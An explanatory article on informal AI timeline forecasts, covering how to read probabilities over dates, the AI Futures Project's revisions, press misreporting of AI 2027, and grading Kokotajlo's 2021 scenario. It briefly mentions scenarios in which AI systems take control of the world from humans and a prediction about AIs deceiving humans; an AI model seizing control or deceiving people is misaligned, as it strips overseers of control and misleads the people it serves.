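# Informal public forecasts of AI progress: how to assess them and how forecasters revise their timelines

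## What an informal AI forecast is and how to read one

An informal AI forecast is a public prediction about AI progress that a named person makes quickly or leaves unfinished, with some statement of how unsure they are. Such forecasts appear in blog posts, podcasts and social media posts. Most predict when AI will reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution, meaning a spread of probabilities over the dates when AI might reach that level, although many people quote only a single year from it.

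Forecasting tournaments and prediction sites have stricter rules than informal forecasts do. A question on Metaculus, a website where members enter probabilities for future events, has fixed wording, a deadline and someone who judges the outcome. A blog post has no such judge, and its author can write "AGI" without saying what would count as AGI.

Even when a forecast answers a fixed question that can be clearly resolved, the forecaster's view of what readers care about may remain unclear. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance on Metaculus to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. His colleague Eli Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's past views for the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and could only guess that this forecast implied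 even odds by about 2070. Lifland added that Metaculus might resolve the question before the arrival of AGI as the group now defines it.

### The main forms

The longest form is the year-by-year scenario, a story of how events might go. For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way up to 2026, then posted the unfinished story for comments. The shortest form is the personal median date, by which someone thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who gathers public predictions every year, quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose median for "a typical AGI definition" was 2031, though he said he would have no right to be surprised by 2028. A year-ahead list covers many events over the next twelve months. In her list for 2026, the forecaster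 Ajeya Cotra gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance.

A draft report has a model and an argument behind it, but its authors post it before they have finished checking it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) opens with a warning that the modelling might contain errors and a request that readers correct them. The last kind of forecast is the survey answer, which is often a number given without reasoning. Lifland gave 2038 as his median for AGI in a workshop survey in January 2024, and two years later he could no longer recall exactly why he had moved to that date.

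Scenarios are the easiest of these to misread. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan asked how readers should take AI 2027, the group's April 2025 scenario. Lifland answered that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Every added detail is one more thing that can turn out wrong. For instance, the team had to give its fictional AIs specific goals, and Lifland recalled thinking the ones it chose had only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

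A writer also can't build a good scenario by picking the most likely event at each step. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The event is unlikely in any single month, so a writer who followed this rule would never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A scenario made only of likely steps therefore has too few dramatic events. Readers should expect many of the details to be wrong, and look for the writer's actual beliefs in the main points, such as the rough date and how quickly one stage follows another.

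### Probabilities over dates

Some forecasters state their uncertainty only in words. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, said in July that fully automated AI research would be a shock in 2026, was "imaginable" in 2027 and felt "plausible" in 2028. One listener may take "plausible" for 20% and another for 60%. Numbers avoid that problem, but they need some reading too. Here is an invented forecast, from someone writing at the start of 2026 about the arrival of some powerful kind of AI:

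| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 17% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The row for 2031–2035 holds more probability, but it covers five years. The median is the date with half the probability before it, and it falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The median is three years later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. The event cannot happen before today, but it could happen decades from now. Someone who holds these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 77% chance that 2027 will end without the event.

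An interval shows how wide the spread is. Forecasters usually give the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability. In the table, it runs from 2027 to 2050. Forecasters seldom quote an average date because some of the probability is assigned to "never" (the last row), which has no date to average.

Real forecasts have much the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord remarks that academics who name a year mean the median, while most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He suggests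 that a policymaker who really understood Kokotajlo's curve might sum it up as "no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this undersells the forecast, and it does, because the curve also put a 28% chance on arrival during the current US presidential term, which is high for so large an event.

Other forecasts are even wider. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. He also reproduces results from surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers had 80% intervals that ran from years to centuries. The expected wait shrank by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

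Confusing the mode with the median has led to inaccurate news reports. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, but the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode, as co-author Scott Alexander explained at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In early 2026, The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared that old mode with the output of the group's new model and reported the difference as a delay in the forecast. They also attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo, although the website had computed it from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

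The same episode shows why it matters whether a date is a model's output or a person's belief, which the group calls an "all-things-considered" forecast. The two can differ by years. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a leading company's best engineers at any coding task. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or had left something out.

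### Milestones and conditions

A milestone is the level of ability, or the effect on the world, that someone is forecasting. A forecaster can give different dates for different milestones without having changed their mind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given a median of 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. A careless reader could quote either year as his forecast for AGI.

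The AI Futures Project defines two of its milestones by what a company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as arriving when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is higher still, because it must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. On the same day in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, while their individual estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. "AGI in 2027" would be a poor summary of these forecasts because it doesn't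 distinguish between the two milestones.

Definitions vary much more across the field. Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI whom Ord cites as a proponent of long timelines, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. One programmer in Taylor's collection defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and offered to bet up to $100,000 on seeing it by the end of 2025. Taylor marked that prediction false. She thinks the term "AGI" is becoming less useful. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can sensibly talk about entering the cloud, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered it. By early 2026, a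 piece in *Nature* was already arguing that existing systems qualified as AGI.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their dates describe how soon companies could reach a milestone if nobody held them back. A reader who expects governments to intervene could accept all of their reasoning and still expect later dates. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists confusing "could" with "will" among the mistakes Ord sees most often.

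### The measures forecasters watch

Nobody can observe the distance to AGI directly, so forecasters follow a few quantities that they can estimate now and extend into the future.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces it from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May the newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters care most about the doubling time, which Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from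 GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025.

The recent values are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and left few that could set an upper limit. Sixteen hours is already at the limit of what the test can measure, and in November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. By a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin passes on, a model always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart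 with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found far shorter horizons in that data and a widening gap.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale on which Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The points have no natural unit, but Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. A high score does not mean that a model can do an employee's work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including these two, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for staff. A single score can also hide uneven skills. Jaeho Lee,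 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that this earlier OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but trailed a Claude model on software.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers, so 2x means they work twice as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4x in an April 2026 survey, but Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was 2x, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Uplift differs from the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on ideas and on computer chips for experiments. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7x acceleration to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7x more productive.

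Company revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, regardless of benchmark scores. Forecasters usually quote it as an annualised rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wiblin, who expected Anthropic and OpenAI together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue is less open to wishful reporting than a staff survey, but it also changes with prices and with the share of its chips that a company rents to customers instead of using for research. Extrapolating revenue growth can be badly misleading. Wiblin calculated that at the pace of early 2026, Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's current economic output in early 2028.

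## Why publish a forecast before it is finished

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, although he knew the story was full of guesses and it had no ending. He could draw on some published estimates of how fast AI companies were scaling up their models, but not on METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index. The story became his most popular blog post. Enough time has passed to compare the benefits he hoped for with the ones he got.

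### One year at a time

The post came out of a workshop that Kokotajlo (2021) had announced in June in *Vignettes workshop*. Participants would write plausible future histories of the world, which he called vignettes, then read one another's and criticise the implausible parts. They might ask, for example, whether the US government would do something at a certain point in the story, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

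Kokotajlo wrote his own vignette one year at a time, treating each finished year as fact when he wrote the next. Forecasters call this conditioning, and it keeps the years consistent with one another. In his 2023, for example, AI training uses up a large part of the world's supply of advanced chips. In 2024 the shortage eases because manufacturers have had time to build new factories. In 2026 AI assistants become useful, demand jumps and a new shortage begins. Someone who forecast each year separately could easily have missed this cycle. Kokotajlo pointed out that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not the order in which real events happen.

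He also wanted dates and quantities, because most serious discussion of the future of AI was abstract. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had asked for someone to write down the size of the world economy in each year until runaway AI progress began. The only consistent version Shlegeris could write himself was one in which progress was ridiculously fast.

Kokotajlo said he stopped at 2026 to get feedback. He planned to post the first five years, use the comments to write 2027 and later years, and continue until the story reached utopia, extinction or some other end. In December 2022 he added that AI systems took control of the world from humans in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had found this difficult and confusing to write and wanted the rest online first. By April 2025, in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he was saying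 that he had "chickened out". He never published the 2027 chapter, so the feedback did not serve its stated purpose. The closest thing to a continuation is AI 2027, which he and Eli Lifland began in early 2024.

### What writers and readers find out

Kokotajlo expected to learn from the writing itself. A person can believe for years that AI progress will be fast without noticing that part of what they expect makes no sense, but they will notice when they have to write down what happens next. He found many such problems. At several points he decided that a step seemed implausible, couldn't think of anything better and moved on.

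Lifland told Filan that he and his AI 2027 coauthors had tried to write a hopeful ending in which humanity does well even if two or three months of slowdown are not enough to make AI safe. They could not make the international politics believable. In the hopeful ending they published, a short slowdown is enough, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in it than it should. Trying to write a longer slowdown showed them how much their hopes depended on a quick technical fix, which they might not have noticed if they had only written down a probability. Their failure to write one doesn't prove that a longer slowdown is impossible.

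Writing a forecast as a story can also raise new questions. The 2026 chapter of Kokotajlo's post describes "chatbot class consciousness", a play on Marx's term for workers' awareness of their shared position. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots by then, and many ask what it is like to be one. Companies train the chatbots to answer consistently. Users find flat denials boring, so the chatbots end up describing their pains and pleasures and complaining that the system is rigged. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves when he reached that part while writing. The question was a good one, even though he considers his answer only partly right.

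A forecaster can write a story without checking the costs. In the same chapter, AI companions play video games with their users. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had not realised how expensive it would be for a model to process a game's images, or how little revenue the feature would bring in. He said he should have done some "napkin math".

Readers caught other mistakes, some of them quickly. Kokotajlo had written that people in 2022 would pay for chatbots because they were fun. The day after posting, he learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and a market of $420 million a year. One article put the global market at about $2 billion and expected it to grow by around 30% a year. He added the figures in a marked edit and predicted faster growth. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, objected to the 2024 chapter's claim that most of America gets its news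 from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites. She pointed out that many Americans over 40 get their news from television, radio and print, and that many who read it online go straight to news sites. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably exaggerated.

Both corrections were about things readers could already look up, such as the chatbot market of 2021, rather than predictions for 2026. Grace's point might have led to a bigger change than it did, since the story goes on to describe AI-made propaganda that spreads online and splits the internet into political territories. Kokotajlo kept that storyline. He told Collier that he had basically got that part of the story wrong, although he remains very unsure how much influence AI propaganda has had.

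Private feedback can miss errors. The AI 2027 team collected feedback from more than 100 people before publication, and outside critics still found errors in its timelines model afterwards. A forecaster's views can also change while they polish a draft. Kokotajlo pushed his median for AGI back a year while the team was working on AI 2027. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he explained that by then it was too late to rewrite the whole story.

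### A record with a date on it

People tend to misremember their old predictions as more accurate than they were, and a dated post makes that harder. In his chapter on 2022, Kokotajlo called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "finally obsolete". When a reader later asked whether it really was, Kokotajlo defended the claim but admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and without the written forecast he might easily have remembered expecting a model just like it.

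Only the published part of a forecast gives this protection. In December 2022 Kokotajlo said he wanted it "on the record" that his median in 2021 had been about 2029 and that his story had been heading for an AI takeover in 2027. Readers had to take his word for what was in the unpublished draft. There is better evidence for the median. The AI Futures Project's history of his views includes a public statement from November 2020, in which he gave roughly a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030.

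A scenario with specific dates can also help the people who wrote it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) write in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that their concrete claims have given them another way to forecast AGI, because they can compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario.

Kokotajlo also hoped that publishing his story in 2021 would restrain critics who judged it in hindsight. He fully expected the world to diverge from the story, and wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce their own story from 2021 that was about as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have seen it all coming, but a weaker one to someone who said in 2021 that nobody could know such details, since that person had a good reason not to write a story. Critics who have never made a forecast can also be right about his mistakes.

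The challenge works best when rivals accept it in advance, but few have. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Some people submitted entries, but Lifland told Filan that these were less exciting than the team had hoped, and that he was disappointed by how little good work had built on *AI 2027*.

### Why detail misleads

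A full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, as Kokotajlo told Collier. Each added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, or at best leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 35%. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

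Readers often find a detailed scenario more believable than a bare claim about how it ends, even though adding events can only make the scenario less likely. "AI will take over the world by 2030" sounds far-fetched, but a chain of ten events that each sound reasonable can make the same ending seem almost natural. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he counted this as an advantage. It helps readers who had dismissed a real possibility because they could not picture it, but a vivid story about something that will never happen would also feel real.

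Writers can make the same mistake. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone might dismiss a possibility as crazy, write it out, find that each step makes sense, and then take it more seriously. The writer may have discovered something, but may also have fallen for the conjunction fallacy. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. I would trust the exercise more when it exposes a flaw in the scenario than when it makes the scenario feel more likely.

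<br>

Kokotajlo noticed a related inconsistency in some of his readers, who thought AGI was more than twenty years away but found his 2021 story about right. He argued that they had not realised that the AI abilities in its last chapter would, in real life, be strong evidence that something drastic was about to happen. Their timelines may have been too long, as he implied, or they may have found each step plausible but would have judged the whole sequence unlikely if asked.

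### Borrowed opinions

Forecasters who read one another's posts can count the same evidence more than once. A forecaster who thinks short and long timelines are equally likely might see a test result that is three times as probable if timelines are short. The odds of short timelines then go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A colleague with the same starting point sees the same result and also publishes 75%. If the first forecaster treats the colleague's number as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 9:1, or 90%. Doing the same with a second such colleague's number brings them to 27:1, or 96%, even though all three forecasters saw the same test result.

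The AI Futures Project's history of its members' medians shows that forecasters often influence each other. In 2021 Lifland's view was close to that of Holden Karnofsky, a prominent grantmaker and writer on AI, who gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060. Lifland also assumed then that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, down from 2038, and he attributes this latest change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median later, from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Kokotajlo's change is easier to defend because he could check the argument for flaws. Someone who picks up a group's general outlook has no specific argument to check, and may not know what evidence the outlook is based on.

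In April 2026 the AI Futures Project openly gave some weight to the opinions of some AI company researchers whom its authors respect, who kept saying that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the authors expected. They argued in a footnote that if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then, so it must count at least a little in its favour that some researchers do expect it.

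This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show how much weight the opinions deserve. The authors had already listed new METR results, the impressiveness of Claude Opus 4.6 and the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, among their reasons for expecting earlier dates. The company researchers had presumably seen this evidence too, so their views add information only to the extent that they rest on something else, such as unreleased models. The authors said they did not put too much weight on such claims, and noted that many other researchers expect later dates. They gave no figure for how much of their revision came from these opinions.

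### The delay that newspapers reported

The 2021 post began as a workshop exercise. AI 2027 was meant to reach a much larger audience, and it did. Kokotajlo said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that about a million people had visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were open with these visitors about their uncertainty. In the first footnote, they wrote that their medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story, which showed "something like our mode". Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors also warned that much of the scenario was guesswork, though they praised their own forecasting record in the same passage.

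One line was easy to misread as a forecast of the date. In the scenario, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything over the course of 2027, and the authors called this "roughly our median guess". They seem to have meant the speed of the change, because they added that it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

Even people who followed the subject closely were wrong about when a forecaster had revised his timeline. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication, so he had to explain in the comments that he had moved it before publication.

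In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the team added a note to the foreword repeating the footnote's point, and in December they released their new forecasting model.

The Guardian then ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Washington Post ran "The world has a few more years". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (7 January 2026) described Kokotajlo as a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AI timeline* acknowledged that the scenario had been presented as uncertain, but called 2027 its "central estimate". Capacity based its account of the change on "reporting from multiple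 outlets". When several outlets make the same mistake, they can seem to confirm each other, as can several forecasters who all rely on one test result.

The AI Futures Project published its correction on 27 January. Besides the mix-ups of mode with median and of Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's views, it objected that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was once confident of a 2027 date. Comparing like with like gives smaller changes:

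| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Dates as Capacity reported them | 2027 | early 2030s, for autonomous coding |

The newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later, and Lifland's median had moved by more than three years. But they got the starting point wrong and often named the wrong person, and some reported a shift in a wide probability distribution as the failure of a confident prediction.

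The correction did not end the confusion. In its April update, the group moved its medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. A year after the scenario came out, Observer (2026) correctly reported that the authors had considered AGI by 2027 plausible, but it also called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment." It said the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032 and did not mention the April update.

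### What better labels would fix

The confusion over whose numbers they were was the easiest problem to fix. Lifland's name was already next to the graphs on the model's website, but journalists credited the better-known Kokotajlo anyway. The team made Kokotajlo's settings the default, so reporters who attribute the first number on the page to him will now be correct.

More labels would probably not have prevented the confusion between mode and median. The footnote, the subtitle and the note in the foreword were all in place before the January articles appeared, but the title contained a year. Lifland told Filan that the title was one reason why more people focused on the date than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed when 2027 turned out not to be the median. A title without a year would have helped more than another footnote, but it might also have attracted fewer readers,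 and the authors wanted to be read. Lifland still thinks the attention did good overall, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive soon.

Stating a scenario's purpose clearly takes less effort. The group's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, describes a slower and more open path to superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox begin their summary of Kokotajlo's case for it by explaining that the scenario is a proposal, not a prediction.

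Labels only partly counter the persuasive power of detail. Authors could state the chance that their main points are right and, separately, the chance that the whole story is. Readers who saw "11%" at the top would know the odds, but the story would still feel real as they read it. A second story with a different outcome may work better. The AI 2027 team included two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

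Double counting is mostly a labelling problem. A forecaster could publish one number from before hearing colleagues' opinions and another from after, together with the evidence behind the first. Other forecasters could then use the evidence without also counting opinions that came from it. The AI Futures Project already does part of this. It separates its model's results from its members' overall beliefs, and for *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) each author chose their own weights for three methods of forecasting when AI will automate coding. Lifland's list of past medians also helps, because he gives a reason for most of the changes and says where he has forgotten the reason.

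Official forecasts can need labels as much as rough ones. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of what probability the company assigns to this. Some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggest more than 50%, but others are less clear. If the date passes without such a system, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic had thought that outcome unlikely.

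## Turning loose prose into claims that can be graded

Informal forecasts often lack a probability, a deadline, a threshold or any hint of what evidence would settle them, and two honest graders can fill those gaps differently. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, is a good practice case. In the 2024 chapter, he attributed the easing of the chip shortage to "lots of new fabs" (chip factories) rather than weaker demand.

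### From a sentence to a score

The grader first copies out every passage that commits the writer to a prediction and counts the claims in each. The chip passage contains at least three: the shortage eases in 2024, demand stays high, and many factories open. Some claims are easy to overlook. The same chapter covers a different year from 2022, but it mentions in passing that the first major use of AI persuasion was to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022, and this should be graded as a prediction about that year.

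Each claim then needs a wording that two strangers would judge the same way. "Lots" has to become a number, and "fabs" has to become a particular kind of factory. Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage, who graded the story in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), found seven new factories listed on Wikipedia for 2022 to 2024. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo was therefore right if the claim is restated as "at least five new chip factories open", but wrong if those factories must be able to make leading AI chips. Both readings are fair, so a grader should choose one before looking up the answer, and ask the author if possible.

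The grader also needs to settle the deadline and what counts as evidence in advance. A chapter headed 2024 presumably covers events up to 31 December, but the grader must still decide how to treat something that happened in 2023 or in January 2025. A grader can also choose the wrong evidence for a numerical claim. Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5×10²⁵ computing operations. Spicer gave him high marks for this but cited a model trained with 3.5×10²⁴, about one-fourteenth as many. A reader suggested Grok-2 instead, at about 3×10²⁵, and Spicer corrected his spreadsheet.

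Spicer scored claims on a scale borrowed from the consultancy Arb Research, which had used it in 2022 to grade science fiction writers. Correctness is 0 for a claim that is clearly wrong, 1 for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and 2 for a claim that is clearly right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5: 1 for a claim most people already knew to be true, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculation that follows an existing trend, 4 for a claim that goes beyond the trend or is oddly detailed, and 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. The grader has to judge difficulty from the date of writing, which is hard once the outcome is known.

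Multiplying the two scores gives what Arb called "smartness", from 0 to 10. A half-right claim of the hardest kind gets 5 points, while a fully correct statement of expert consensus gets 4. A wrong claim gets 0, however wild or cautious it was. A writer could therefore try to raise their total by adding any number of wild guesses without risk of lowering it, although the guesses would lower their average.

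Someone else should then score the same list, and readers should be able to see where the graders differ. Spicer showed his scores to Eli Lifland and changed several, though Lifland did not check every claim carefully and does not endorse every score. Arb published its whole spreadsheet and offered readers $5 for each cell they persuaded it to change.

### How "What 2026 looks like" scored

Spicer found 35 claims in the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024. He graded them in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition with an occasional quick search. The table uses his yearly counts, with totals and averages recalculated from them.

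| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Spicer's bottom row has 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which would make only 33 claims. A commenter noticed the mistake but added up the corrected figures wrongly and got 37. Spicer also reported an average correctness of 1.43, but his yearly counts give 1.34. He may have swapped two digits or calculated the average from a different version of his scores. The error is too small to change the overall picture, and an outsider could find it only because he published the yearly counts.

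More than half of the claims were completely right, which impressed Spicer because Kokotajlo had not meant the story as a list of predictions. Accuracy fell from year to year, as expected when each chapter builds on the one before. It also seemed to Spicer that the technical claims did better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Two of the claims that impressed Spicer most were Kokotajlo's predictions that by 2023 revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so, and that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023. The worst misses included the claim about new chip factories and the claim that hype would fade in 2024 as growth in the number of chatbot users slowed. Every claim Spicer marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo was not wrong about anything experts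 already agreed on.

For comparison, Spicer quotes Arb's figures for Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 for smartness. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the typical difficulty of the claims that earned points, which was about 3.0 for Asimov and 2.5 for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was right more often, but on somewhat easier claims. The comparison is loose because Asimov was writing about events 36 years away on average, and different people graded the two men.

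### Handing the job to a language model

Reading old posts and looking up what happened is slow. Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Spicer tested whether a language model could do the rest, starting with a single newspaper article by Asimov. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, he reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

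Kokotajlo's story was harder. Spicer gave it to o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, in short chunks and had the model go over each chunk twice. It listed 29 predictions, and he accepted 23. It caught two that he had missed, the vaccine claim and a remark about the chatbot market that contains the word "predict". But it also merged separate claims and missed some predictions that something would not happen, such as the claim that AIs in 2024 would not deceive humans in any clever way. It gave a passage about Taiwan a deadline of 2030, which Kokotajlo had never mentioned, and then graded the claim as if 2030 had already come.

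The model o3-mini graded the claims badly. Its correctness scores for 2022 and 2023 differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Spicer marked 12 of the 19 claims in those two chapters right, 5 partly right and 2 wrong, so giving every claim a 2 would have produced an average difference of only 0.47. The model had no web access, and Spicer thought a version with search might reduce the difference to about 0.2.

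Newer systems do have search, and they make few mistakes on carefully worded questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and look up the answers in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 131 on which they disagreed. A human forecaster then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors, two of them wrong answers and two of them answers to questions that the agents should have thrown out. About 71% of the answers were "no", so a grader who always said "no" would have made far more mistakes.

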